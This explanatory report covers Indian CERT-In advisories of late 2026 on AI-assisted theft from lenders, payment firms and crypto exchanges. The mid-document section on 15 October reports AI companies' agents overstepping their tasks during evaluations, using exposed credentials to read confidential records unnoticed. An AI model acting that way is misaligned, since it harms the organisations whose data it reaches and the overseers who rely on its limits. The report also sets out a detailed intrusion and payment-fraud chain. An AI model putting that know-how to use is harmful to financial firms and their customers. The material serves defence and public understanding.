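# CERT-In's November 2026 warning of AI-assisted attacks on crypto exchanges and financial firms

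## CERT-In, payment interfaces and crypto wallets

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents, warned that an attacker was using AI hacking tools against Indian non-bank lenders, fintech firms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacker made unauthorised transfers through the victims' own payment systems, and stole wallet keys from exchanges and drained the wallets. CERT-In calls the attacker CRAFTY FALCON, a label that does not identify any person, group or country.

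### The agency and its powers

CERT-In has operated since 2004, according to the agency's answers in TaxGuru's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*. It sits under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and is neither a police force nor a financial regulator. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, licenses and supervises non-bank lenders. In 2025 CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, or a little more than one advisory a week, according to Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), a government explainer.

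CERT-In's Computer Security Incident Response Team for the Financial Sector (CSIRT-Fin) focuses on banks, insurers and other financial firms. It coordinates the response to attacks on them, shares information among them and gives guidance. Poireault calls it CERT-Fin.

CERT-In's authority comes from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. Subsection (4), as reproduced in Lawgist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*, lists the agency's functions, which include issuing "guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers". Ignoring these carries no penalty. Subsection (6) lets CERT-In demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, data centres, companies "and any other person". Failing to comply is a crime under subsection (7), punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. On 30 November 2023, an amendment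 raised the maximum fine from one lakh rupees (100,000) to one crore (10 million), as MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) records. Older summaries of the law still give the smaller figure. A court can take up a case only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files the complaint.

The warning of 4 November was an advisory, so a lender would not commit an offence under section 70B by failing to act on it. But a lender that noticed a break-in and did not report it would risk prosecution, because a binding direction requires it to report incidents.

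CERT-In issued that direction on 28 April 2022. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require every company, service provider, data centre and government organisation to report listed types of incident within six hours. The previous standard was "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*. The twenty listed types include unauthorised access to systems or data, attacks affecting digital payment systems, suspicious activity on cloud servers, and attacks on virtual asset exchanges and custodian wallets (wallets that a company holds on its customers' behalf). Internet Society (2022) counts cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets among the service providers the rule covers.

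The six hours start when the company notices the incident or is told about it, not when the intruder gets in. This leaves a large gap, because a company that can't detect an intrusion has nothing to report until an outsider tells it. An entry of 15 October 2026 in CERT-In's *Advisories* describes intrusions by AI agents into Indian systems, and CERT-In found that the affected organisations could not detect the access on their own.

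The 2022 directions also require companies to keep records that could help investigators reconstruct an attack. Companies must keep the logs of all their systems for a rolling 180 days, within Indian jurisdiction, and hand them over with an incident report or on demand. Exchanges and wallet providers must keep customers' identity and transaction records for five years, in enough detail to reconstruct each transaction, including the parties, their IP addresses, the time, the accounts or public keys involved and the amount. CERT-In can also order a particular company to take protective action by a set deadline, so a measure it has only recommended to everyone could become mandatory for one firm.

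Two other six-hour reporting rules were in the news that month and are easy to confuse with this one. On 4 November CERT-In also published guidelines for AI security audits. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) describes them as requiring reports of AI-related incidents within six hours. That was hardly new, because attacks on AI systems were already on the 2022 list. The other rule comes from the RBI, India's central bank, which requires non-bank payment system operators to notify it within six hours, according to Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026).

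### How a non-bank lender pays out a loan

A non-banking financial company (NBFC) lends money but has no banking licence. It generally has no direct connection to the systems Indian banks use to pay one another, so it keeps its lending money at a partner bank and tells that bank whom to pay. A digital lender may make thousands of small loans a day, too many for staff to type in, so its software sends the instructions through a payment API (application programming interface), which lets one company's system instruct another's to move money. The industry calls this a disbursement API when the payments are loans or similar payouts.

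When a customer requests a loan of 50,000 rupees on her phone, the app sends her application to the lender's servers. A scoring program or a loan officer approves it, and the loan system records the amount, her name and her bank account number. Many lenders then test the account by sending it one rupee and checking that the account holder's name returned with the confirmation matches the name on the application. Next, the payout software writes a payment instruction with the amount, the account number, a code for the borrower's bank branch and a unique reference number. It attaches the secret credentials that the lender's bank issued and sends the instruction to that bank's API.

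Some lenders connect to the bank directly, while others go through a technology provider or a payment aggregator, which collects and pays out money for many merchants. Banks give both kinds of intermediary API access, according to a report on caalley, a website for Indian chartered accountants.

The bank's software now runs its checks, which typically take a second or two. The checks vary by bank, but they normally confirm that the credentials are valid, that the message came from an internet address on the lender's approved list, that the reference number is new, that the lender's account holds enough money and that the amount is within agreed limits. If every check passes, the bank debits the lender and sends the money on, often over IMPS, India's instant payment service, which also runs at night and on weekends. The borrower's bank credits the account number in the message. The lender's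 system then receives a confirmation and marks the loan as paid out.

These checks establish that the message carried the lender's credentials and came from an address the lender uses. The bank has no copy of the loan contract, and its software does not test whether anyone applied for 50,000 rupees, whether the lender approved the application, or whether the account in the message belongs to the borrower. The bank trusts the lender on all of these points. The checks therefore protect well against a stranger but very little against someone already operating inside the lender's systems.

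CERT-In has since pointed to another weakness, one step earlier in the process. Its *Advisories* entry of 20 November 2026 describes attackers who altered the business records that determine who gets paid, then let the ordinary payment process run. The resulting payment can pass the software's checks and the human approvals because the record was already false when it reached them. CERT-In concluded that organisations need to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the payment request.

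Rules on where the money may go help only partly. According to the payments company Cashfree, a 2021 RBI report on digital lending recommended paying loans straight into borrowers' accounts. The RBI made this a requirement the following year. The requirement stops a middleman from handling the borrower's money, but it is a duty on the lender, and the bank's software does not usually check each payment instruction against it.

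The report on caalley describes a stricter proposal that has circulated in the payments industry. Every recipient of an API payment would have to be registered in advance and then wait 48 hours, so that banks could match the recipient's tax number to the account and flag suspicious cases. The delay would give a lender two days to notice a forged instruction, but it would also end instant loans, which many of these lenders sell. Nearly every recipient is new to a lender, so a payment to an unfamiliar account is normal for its business, though it might look odd coming from a household.

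### How an exchange holds its customers' coins

A cryptocurrency exchange can move its coins without going through a partner bank. The coins are entries on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many independent computers. Each entry assigns an amount to an address, and a transfer out of that address needs a digital signature made with the matching wallet key, a long secret number. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough to cover the transfer, but they can't check who made the signature, so anyone who has the key can spend the coins.

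Most customers of an exchange do not hold their own keys. The exchange pools their coins in wallets it controls, and the balance a customer sees is an entry in the exchange's private database. When two customers trade with each other, only the database changes. Coins move on the blockchain when someone deposits or withdraws, or when the exchange shifts funds between its own wallets.

Customers expect withdrawals within minutes, so the exchange needs some keys on machines that can sign transactions at any hour. A hot wallet's key is on an internet-connected system, while a cold wallet's key stays offline, for instance on a device in a vault. Exchanges generally try to keep most of their coins in cold wallets and only a working float in hot ones, which they top up from time to time, so that a thief who gets the hot wallet's key can take only the float. The protection this gives depends on the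 size of the float, which exchanges rarely publish.

Suppose a customer logs in, asks to withdraw a modest sum and confirms the request with a code from her phone. The exchange's software checks her balance, her daily limit and the destination address, which it may compare with lists of addresses linked to crime. If nothing looks wrong, the software approves the withdrawal without human involvement and passes it to a signing service, a program with access to the hot wallet's key. The signing service signs the transfer and sends it to the network. Staff review larger withdrawals and those to suspicious addresses. Moving coins out of a cold wallet normally takes several people, each with a separate key or a fragment of one, under a rule such as three signatures out of five.

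Most of these safeguards exist only inside the exchange. The login, phone code, limits and staff review all come before the transfer is signed, and the network doesn't check them. A thief who has copied the hot wallet's key can sign a transfer on any computer, bypassing the exchange's approval process. Requiring several signatures gives stronger protection because on many blockchains the network enforces that rule, so one stolen key is not enough.

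### Why a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer

After a bank transfer, the money is still in an identifiable bank account, where the police and courts can reach it. The sending bank usually cannot reverse an instant payment by itself, but the receiving bank can block whatever remains in the account. Indian victims can start this process by calling the national helpline, 1930, which works with the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a Home Ministry body. Speed matters because thieves move the money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts used to receive and pass on stolen funds. Once the money has gone through several of these and been withdrawn as cash, little is left to block.

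A blockchain has no receiving bank, and once the network has confirmed a transfer and added further entries on top of it, undoing it would require most of the network's operators to agree to rewrite or override the ledger. In 2016, most of the Ethereum network adopted a software change that returned coins taken from an investment fund called The DAO. The decision split the community and left two rival blockchains, and ordinary theft victims can't count on a repeat. Recovery is more realistic where a company can intervene. The companies behind some dollar-linked coins can freeze them at a given address, and if the thief sends stolen coins to another exchange, that exchange can lock the account. Nobody can seize bitcoin in a wallet the thief controls without obtaining the key.

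### Test systems and AI hacking tools

CRAFTY FALCON typically got in through test environments that were open to the internet, Poireault reports. A test environment, also called staging or UAT (user acceptance testing), is a copy of a lender's or exchange's software on which developers try out changes before release. Companies tend to guard it less closely than the production system, which serves customers and moves real money, partly because the test copy should contain no real money and no working credentials for production.

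Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. It used to take skilled people days or weeks, but AI agents can now do much of the work. CERT-In defines an AI agent as software that can plan work on its own, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over long periods.

An AI hacking tool, which CERT-In calls an "agentic offensive framework", uses such agents to probe and break into systems. Developers often publish these tools openly for legitimate security testing, so attackers can download them too. In its October advisory, CERT-In wrote that attackers kept misusing and rebranding the tools, and that it had seen many copies running on servers in several countries.

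## The warnings of October and November 2026

CERT-In named CRAFTY FALCON in advisory CIAD-2026-0058. Four other advisories from 2026 are relevant to it, as is an alert from I4C, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre.

| Date (2026) | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | CIAD-2026-0020 | What the most capable AI models can do for attackers |
| 9 October | CIAD-2026-0046 | Theft through payment and disbursement APIs |
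| 15 October | CIAD-2026-0049 | AI companies' agents that strayed into Indian systems; criminals using AI hacking tools |
| 4 November | CIAD-2026-0058 | CRAFTY FALCON |
| Reported 5 November | I4C alert | AI-assisted theft from banks, NBFCs and fintech firms |
| 20 November | CIAD-2026-0062 | Altered business records; AI hacking tools outside the financial sector |

The advisories numbered in between were not necessarily about the same thieves. *Latest Alerts*, a list of CERT-In notices kept by the engineering institute IIT Jodhpur, shows that 0047 and 0059 covered Microsoft's monthly security updates and 0056 covered flaws in Apple products. CERT-In does seem to have been busier than usual. If it numbers advisories in order, it issued 17 between 9 October and 20 November, after 45 in the nine months before.

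### April: a warning about capabilities

On 26 April CERT-In published "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" and rated it high severity, according to Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026). The agency warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, could find software flaws, write code to exploit them, scout a target and run a multi-stage attack with very little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. Both headlines link the advisory to concerns about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Kumar (2026) writes in *India Raises the Alarm* that the main change was in who could attack, which was no longer limited to well-equipped states and organised criminal rings.

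CERT-In's April advisory covered what AI could do for any attacker. In October the agency began to describe thefts and break-ins that had already happened in India.

### 9 October: stolen credentials and payment APIs

CIAD-2026-0046 warned of attacks on non-bank lenders, digital lenders, fintech firms, payment providers and wallet operators. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), the attackers stole API credentials, used them to call the victims' fund-transfer and disbursement APIs directly, and sent the money to mule accounts. The Hacker News says the attackers may have used AI-assisted tools, but gives no further detail on the role of AI.

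In India, "wallet operators" can mean companies that run prepaid payment apps, which hold rupees, or companies that hold cryptocurrency. It is therefore unclear whether CERT-In already had crypto thefts in mind four weeks before it listed exchanges by name.

Reports also differ on who could read the October warning. Poireault writes that some victims had received a restricted-distribution advisory in early October about attackers exploiting payment and disbursement APIs. But The Hacker News linked to CIAD-2026-0046 on CERT-In's public website on 16 October, so that advisory was public within a week of its date. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In: AI Cyber Gang Targets Banks, Fintech Firms* (2026) describes the November advisory as an update to "an October 9 warning", which suggests that all three outlets are covering the same episode.

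CERT-In may have sent selected firms a confidential notice in the first days of October and then published a separate advisory on the 9th. Or it may have restricted 0046 at first and put it on the website later. The first account seems a little more likely, because agencies often give exposed firms details that they would not publish, but none of the reports confirms either account. There is less doubt about the 15 October advisory, which was on the public site by the following day.

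The answer affects how harshly to judge the robbed firms. Lenders on the restricted list had a direct warning and perhaps a few days' head start, while others had to notice a new entry on a government web page among routine notices about browsers and phones. Poireault's wording implies that at least some of the later victims were not on the list.

### 15 October: stray test agents and a criminal campaign

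CERT-In rated its next advisory, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", critical. It covers two sets of intrusions by AI agents. In one, agents belonging to AI companies broke into systems without the companies intending it. In the other, criminals used agents to steal.

Several AI companies told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluations on the open internet. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions. In separate operations, agents rediscovered and reused the same exposed credential. None of the affected organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of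 the cases only because the AI companies reviewed their own activity and reported what they found.

In these cases, CERT-In described agents reading records, not moving money. The Hacker News points out that the agency did not name the AI companies, their models or the organisations. CERT-In also did not say how many companies or organisations were involved, whether the agents had copied or kept any data, or whether anyone had told the organisations whose records they read.

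CERT-In found the criminal campaign through threat hunting, or searching for signs of intruders without waiting for a victim to report an attack. The attackers wanted money and used publicly available AI hacking tools, which CERT-In says cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. It also says that several agents worked in parallel for "hours to days". Both can be true if the longer figure includes time spent finding a way in, but CERT-In does not explain how it measured either. Victims that repaired only part of the damage suffered another, larger attack within days.

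Nothing in the advisory suggests that AI companies' models robbed Indian lenders, but the two sets of incidents do share causes. CERT-In calls the weaknesses "conventional", and The Hacker News lists many of them: passwords and keys in source code, old test APIs still reachable from the internet, payment API keys stored as plain text, unpatched software, and accounts with weak passwords or no second login check. For example, an organisation that left a key in a public repository was exposed to both careless evaluations and thieves.

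According to The Hacker News, CERT-In had not said by mid-October whether this criminal campaign was connected with the payment thefts of 9 October. The November advisory makes a connection look probable. It follows up the payment API warning and describes two features also seen in the 15 October campaign, the use of public AI hacking tools and repeat attacks on victims that had not fully repaired their systems. But many criminals could use the same tools and return to the same systems, so these similarities do not prove that CRAFTY FALCON was behind every case.

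### 4 November: CRAFTY FALCON

On 19 October the RBI also told financial firms to treat systems as compromised after a credential leak until a forensic review cleared them, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026). VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reported on 30 October that the RBI was asking banks for proof that they complied with existing rules.

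CIAD-2026-0058 named the attacker. It also named particular AI hacking tools that CERT-In had observed in use against the affected firms, whereas the October payment warning had only raised the possibility of AI-assisted tools. Poireault's article, though second-hand, is the fullest account of what the agency wrote.

CERT-In described a "significant escalation" in a campaign already under way, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). Organisations were still reporting successful break-ins, including some that had taken corrective measures after earlier warnings. In several cases, the attackers had returned to firms that had not fully fixed known weaknesses, a problem the agency called "incomplete remediation", as quoted by Poireault.

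That phrase puts the responsibility on the victims, perhaps fairly. Changing one stolen password does little good if the intruder has copied others or left a second way in. But an outsider can't tell from it whether the firms ignored instructions or followed them and found they weren't enough. The October warnings may have led to repairs that fixed the weakness the attackers used first but not the one they used next.

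CERT-In also reported that the attacks tended to come at weekends, on holidays and at other times when fewer people were watching. By the time staff returned to work, the stolen money could have passed through several mule accounts. The advisory appeared four days before Diwali, one of India's biggest holidays, which fell on a Sunday in 2026.

### The target list

The categories of target, in the order in which Deccan Chronicle gives them, are:

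- non-banking financial companies (NBFCs)
- digital lending platforms
- fintech firms
- payment aggregators
- payment service providers
- cryptocurrency exchanges

Poireault lists the same categories in the same order. His wording differs only in the phrase "non-banking financial companies, including digital lending platforms", which treats digital lenders as a kind of NBFC. Many digital lenders are NBFCs, but others find borrowers on behalf of a licensed lender.

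Exchanges are listed last, and the other five categories all lend or move ordinary money. Similarly, most of Poireault's account of the attacker's methods concerns getting into a company's systems and making payments through its APIs. He covers the theft of wallet keys and the draining of wallets in one sentence. That sentence also mentions "virtual digital asset service providers", using the Indian legal term for cryptocurrency and similar holdings. The advisory is therefore evidence that exchanges were among the targets, but poor evidence that they were the main ones. It gives no indication of how much of the losses was in cryptocurrency and how much was in rupees.

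### The I4C alert and the question of banks

Banks do not appear in either version of the target list, although Deccan Chronicle's own headline names them as targets. IANS reports that CERT-In addressed the warning to banks as well as NBFCs and fintech firms, and that banks were among the organisations reporting successful intrusions.

The difference may come from an I4C alert that reached the press at almost the same time. I4C's National Cybercrime Threat Analysis Unit and CERT-In had noticed a trend of attacks on banks, NBFCs and fintech companies, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. IANS names the same three groups, so its reporter may have drawn on both documents. CERT-In may instead have mentioned banks in the November advisory but outside the list of targets. The safest reading is that the list, as reported, did not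 include banks, but that Indian authorities counted them among the victims of similar attacks that week.

Banks had reason to pay attention either way, because the lenders' accounts and the mule accounts are all at banks. A bank can be central to one of these thefts even if nobody has broken into its computers.

The I4C alert was also the only one of the autumn's warnings to indicate the sums involved, though only vaguely. It reported "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions in individual cases, meaning at least 20 million rupees each. According to the alert, the attackers exploited unpatched or badly configured internet-facing servers, including the interfaces through which customers make complaints. They spread the proceeds across mule accounts at several banks, using IMPS and NEFT (National Electronic Funds Transfer, another Indian interbank transfer system), and then deleted records to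 make investigation harder.

CERT-In already requires companies to keep 180 days of logs, but an intruder with enough access can delete logs stored on the same systems as the company's other data. The rule helps investigators only if a copy exists somewhere the intruder can't reach.

I4C did not include cryptocurrency exchanges among the groups it named, probably because its alert was about fraud through payment systems and mule accounts. The omission does not necessarily mean that I4C doubted the wallet thefts.

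### What CERT-In did not disclose

Press accounts of the November advisory report no victim names, victim count or total losses from CERT-In. Reporters would almost certainly have led with such figures if the agency had supplied them. The accounts also do not break down the victims by type of firm, so it is impossible to say how many exchanges' wallets CRAFTY FALCON emptied.

CERT-In must have known more than it published. The 2022 directions require companies to report a break-in within six hours of noticing it, so the agency should at least have had a count of reported cases. It may have kept quiet to protect an investigation, or because naming a small lender could frighten the banks and investors that fund it. Without a number, "significant escalation" could describe a rise from three cases to ten or from thirty to three hundred.

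IANS reported that State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender, had suffered cyberattacks in October. It did not attribute the names to CERT-In or say that CRAFTY FALCON was responsible. Two of the three are banks, which may be another reason why coverage of the November advisory mentioned banks.

A week earlier, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi had put the losses of small finance companies at more than 300 crore (3 billion) rupees. This figure was published before CERT-In had named the attacker and covers only small finance companies, so it can't be used as a total for the campaign or as an estimate of losses at exchanges.

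The Hacker News noted that CERT-In published no indicators of compromise for either set of incidents in its 15 October advisory. These are traces, such as the internet addresses an intruder used or the fingerprints of its files, that a company can search for in its own logs. Without them, a lender that read the advisory could check whether it had the same weaknesses but could not quickly find out whether the same attackers had already broken in. Unless CERT-In was passing the indicators to firms privately, this was a serious omission, because the agency had just found victims unable to detect intrusions on their own.

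### 20 November: payments that pass every check

CERT-In rated CIAD-2026-0062 critical too. The incidents in it took place outside the financial sector, affecting technology companies that support government-linked payments and platforms that pay vendors or business partners. CERT-In found that the attackers had altered payment records, or the approval arrangements around them, before the ordinary payment process ran, rather than relying only on exploiting payment APIs.

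Suppose a delivery platform owes a packaging supplier 800,000 rupees for boxes it has received. An intruder changes the supplier's bank account number in the platform's database to that of a mule account. On the due date, the software finds a genuine invoice and prepares a payment. A manager sees that the amount matches the invoice and approves the payment. The platform's bank receives an instruction with the right credentials, from the right internet address and within the agreed limits, and pays the mule account. Nobody has forged a payment instruction or stolen an API key, and each check has worked as intended.

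The checks fail because they all depend on the same record. The manager compares the payment with the invoice but takes the account number from the database. A name check on the receiving account, like the one-rupee test that lenders use, would help only if the software compared the result with a name that the intruder had not also changed. An intruder could also exploit the approval process, for instance by changing the list of people entitled to approve payments and then using a user account they control to approve one.

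CERT-In attributes the thefts to gaps in independent verification, in the review of changes to records, and in reconciliation (comparing the payments a company has made with what it owed and to whom). The delivery platform might first learn of the theft weeks later, when the supplier calls to ask where its money is and the mule account has already been emptied.

This differs from the problem in the 9 October advisory, where attackers used stolen credentials to send payment instructions that the victim's business had never generated. A company could in principle catch those by matching each payment to an approved loan, but a payment based on an altered record still matches. The company has to check when the account number last changed, who changed it, and whether the payee confirmed the change through another channel.

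The advisory also covers AI hacking tools, which CERT-In had found in attacks on businesses, technology providers, government bodies, and academic and research institutions. The attackers automated the search for exposed systems and quickly built exploits for known flaws, partly by studying the software updates meant to fix them. CERT-In says these findings came from "separate threat-hunting activities", and its description of the altered-record thefts does not mention AI.

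Some of the coverage did not keep that separation. *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026), an IANS agency report published by Prokerala, describes criminals using AI-powered tools to manipulate business payment workflows. CERT-In did not make that claim about these cases. The criminals may have used AI, since AI agents can search a database for supplier records as well as they can search for open servers, but a dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen password, could alter an account number without it.

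CERT-In does not link the altered records to CRAFTY FALCON. It opens the advisory by citing its recent warnings about payment systems and AI-assisted attacks, and says that unauthorised payments are not limited to banking, financial services and insurance. Prokerala takes this to mean that the attacks had spread beyond finance. That is a fair description of the problem, but it does not show whether the same people were responsible. CERT-In had coined the name CRAFTY FALCON only 16 days earlier and did not use it in describing these thefts. The altered-record cases should not be counted as CRAFTY FALCON attacks unless the agency makes the connection.

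## From an exposed test system to unauthorised bank transfers

In its November advisory, CERT-In described how CRAFTY FALCON got from a neglected test server to a victim's bank account. The description combines the agency's findings from different firms, and no single published case includes every step. An intruder who found a bank credential early could have skipped several steps. Press accounts agree on the main points, but they all summarise the same document, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

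### Two ways in

The attacker started with AI hacking tools but no passwords, and usually got in through a test environment that anyone on the internet could reach. A lender might open a test environment to the internet because outside developers, a partner bank's engineers and the staff who must approve a new feature all need to try it, often from different places, and this is quicker than setting up a secure connection for each of them. The system may stay up after the trial ends because nobody is responsible for switching it off.

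Breaking in gave the attacker a computer inside the lender's network that ran the lender's software and that probably few people were monitoring. The lender had assumed that a test system holding no real money needed little protection, which would have been reasonable if the system had been completely isolated from everything else.

The other way in was through a newly published software flaw. When a software maker announces an update that fixes a weakness, criminals learn that anyone who has not installed the update is exposed. Poireault reports that CRAFTY FALCON used such flaws as soon as they became public, and sometimes left a small program on the victim's web server to control the machine remotely. I4C also described break-ins through unpatched servers.

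The victim misjudged how long it had to install an update. Companies that handle payments often try an update on a test copy first, in case it breaks something, and install it on the production system days or weeks later. That schedule is safe only if attackers also need that long to turn an announcement into a working attack.

New flaws probably explain only some of the break-ins. *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described the security gaps in CERT-In's 15 October cases as old and well known. A test server left open to the internet is the same kind of gap. CERT-In has not published how many victims were breached through each method.

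### From the test copy to the production system

Access to a test environment alone doesn't let an intruder transfer money. CRAFTY FALCON moved from the test environment into production using passwords, authentication tokens or network connections that the two shared. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026) lists the same three routes.

A shared password is the simplest of these. Suppose a developer copies the settings file from the production loan system to a test server so that a trial will behave realistically. The file contains the password to the live customer database. It stays on the test server after the trial, and months later an intruder opens it and finds the password.

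An authentication token is a digital credential that a program presents instead of a password, and it usually expires after a limited time. If the test and live systems accept tokens from the same login service, a token obtained in the test system may also work in the live one. The two systems may be connected over a network only so that staff can copy fresh data into the test system each week, but an intruder in the test system can try to use that connection to reach the live one.

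Whichever route the attacker took, it could then act inside the production system as if it were an employee or one of the company's own programs. The assumption that the test and production environments were separate was wrong. They may well have been separate on the company's network diagram, and staff may not have known about the copied file.

Shared credentials also make a break-in hard to clean up. The company must find every place it used an exposed password, and changing the password in one place can stop a program elsewhere from working.

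This may partly explain why firms suffered repeat attacks. In the advisory, as Business Standard quotes it, CERT-In reported successful attacks on companies that "had already received the earlier restricted advisories and had undertaken remediation". The quotation shows that CERT-In sent confidential warnings before November, but not whether the 9 October advisory was one of them.

### Studying the victim's software

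Every lender's software is different, so even with access to a live system, the attacker still had to find out which program sends money, what information that program needs and which checks come first. Poireault reports that CRAFTY FALCON reverse-engineered its victims' applications, working out how they functioned from the software itself, and then built attacks tailored to each company.

Some of this material is easy to get. Anyone can download a lender's mobile app, and a test server normally holds a copy of the programs that run on the company's own machines. The app and the copied programs gave the attacker something like an employee's knowledge of the payment process.

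It then used altered versions of the victim companies' applications, which IANS describes as modified mobile apps, to send unauthorised requests to the companies' APIs. The method worked against companies that had left some of the checking to the app because they assumed only their genuine app would contact the API.

An app might hide the "confirm" button until the customer types in a code from a text message. This protects against a tampered app only if the company's server also verifies the code. If the server relies on the app's check, an attacker can skip it by altering the app on a device they control. Software developers have known about this mistake for decades. It persists partly because the genuine app always performs the check, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the gap.

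The attackers also defeated checks that accept requests only from trusted network addresses.

### Commands through the cloud provider

Many lenders and fintech firms run their systems on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS Systems Manager lets a small technical team manage many servers by running commands on them from one place. AWS Lambda runs short programs on request, so the customer does not have to maintain a server for them.

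Once CRAFTY FALCON had sufficient permissions in a victim's cloud account, it used these two services to run commands and install malicious files. This extended its control from one machine to potentially every machine the account managed. At a cryptocurrency exchange, access to the right machine could also expose wallet keys.

The services also made the attacker harder to detect. Security software looks for unfamiliar programs and logins from unusual places, but these commands came through a tool that the company's own administrators might use every day. The victims had assumed that anyone sending commands through it was authorised to do so. The cloud provider can normally record such a command and the account that issued it, but the record will look suspicious only to someone who knows that the account's owner was asleep at the time or had no reason to access that server.

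The attackers abused permissions that the victims had granted to their own staff and software. CERT-In had already found excessive cloud permissions in its 15 October cases. Neither Poireault nor Business Standard reports a flaw in Amazon's services.

### Payment instructions with genuine credentials

The attacker could now request bank transfers, because it had a way into the production system, knew how the system worked and, in many cases, had the credentials the company used to instruct its bank.

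CERT-In's 9 October advisory described thieves using stolen API credentials for connections to a payment aggregator, a payment gateway (a service that passes payments between a business and the banking system) and a partner bank. According to EconoTimes, the agency found that this bypassed application-level controls, the checks built into the company's own software.

A lender's software may require a loan officer to approve each loan and a second employee to release large payments, but those rules apply only to payments that start in the loan system. A thief who holds the lender's bank credential can write a payment instruction and send it directly to the bank's API, so neither employee sees it. The lender and the bank had both assumed that any instruction carrying the lender's credentials would already have gone through the lender's approvals.

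An attacker could also make the lender's own payment program send the instruction. This fraud may be harder to detect, because the payments may have matching entries in the lender's books and look like ordinary business until someone checks whether the borrowers exist. If the attacker instead sent the instruction straight to the bank, comparing the bank statement with the lender's books would reveal payments with no corresponding loan. CERT-In has not said which method was more common.

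CRAFTY FALCON also abused the merchant settlement APIs of payment aggregators. When a shopper pays a small online shop, the aggregator often receives the money first and pays it to the shop later, along with the money from other sales. The settlement API sends out those payments. It is attractive to a thief because an aggregator may be holding the takings of thousands of merchants at once, and because the API routinely sends large sums to many different accounts. The aggregator still owes the merchants their money after a theft, so it may bear the loss.

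### The one-rupee test

Before attempting large transfers, the attacker sent tiny ones, for instance of one rupee. Both Poireault and IANS describe this step.

When a one-rupee payment arrives, the thief knows that the stolen credentials work, that the bank accepts the instruction, and that the receiving account is open and can take money. If the credentials still work a few hours later, the company has probably not noticed. Testing 700 receiving accounts this way would use 700 rupees, or less than $10, of the victim's money.

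The method works especially well against lenders that already send one-rupee payments to check account holders' names. A lender that approves 2,000 loans a day might make 2,000 such payments, so a few extra would not stand out. An alert set only for large amounts would miss them. The victim in this case wrongly treated small payments as harmless.

These tests could still give a lender a last warning before serious losses begin. Genuine one-rupee payments belong to loan applications, so a lender that matched even its smallest payments to applications as they went out could spot a thief's test, unless the thief had also created a false application. The amount of warning would depend on how long the thief waited after the test, and the published accounts don't include any timings.

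### Why weekends and holidays helped

India's NEFT payment system, like IMPS, runs day and night. It has operated every day of the year since December 2019, settling payments in half-hourly batches. A thief can therefore move money just as easily on a Sunday night, when most of the people who might stop him are off work.

To stop the transfers, someone at the lender has to notice that the balance has fallen, find out why and persuade a manager to shut down payments, which also means refusing loans to real customers. The lender then has to reach someone at its bank with the authority to block the connection, and the bank has to contact the banks that received the money. Each of these calls may take minutes on a working afternoon and hours on a holiday. The finance staff who compare payments with loans may not be due to check them until the next working day.

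The account might also hold more money over a long weekend, because a lender that expects to keep making loans while its finance team is away has to leave enough at the bank to cover them. No published report says the attackers took advantage of this, but an intruder already inside the system could see the balance.

A theft before the first October warning shows how fast such an attack can be. VK Venture, a fintech firm in Vashi, Navi Mumbai, lost 1.98 crore (19.8 million) rupees in 57 transfers within 94 minutes, according to Assainar's *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud*. The firm discovered the theft on 2 October, a national holiday, because payments to retailers had stopped going through. Police were tracing the receiving accounts and examining how the thieves had got in. The case resembles those CERT-In described, but there is no public evidence that CRAFTY FALCON was responsible.

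At that speed, it may not matter much whether the theft happens on a working day, because many companies would fail to notice and stop 57 payments within an hour and a half even then. A holiday gives the thief more time afterwards, while the money is still in bank accounts that somebody could freeze.

### Mule accounts and deleted records

I4C found that the stolen money went to mule accounts at several banks. The thieves then quickly transferred it again or withdrew it, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026).

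IMPS is faster than NEFT, but it has a limit on each payment, which the RBI raised to 500,000 rupees in 2021. NEFT can take up to about half an hour longer, but the RBI sets no upper limit, although individual banks may. A thief trying to move a large sum quickly can split it into many IMPS payments or send fewer, larger ones by NEFT.

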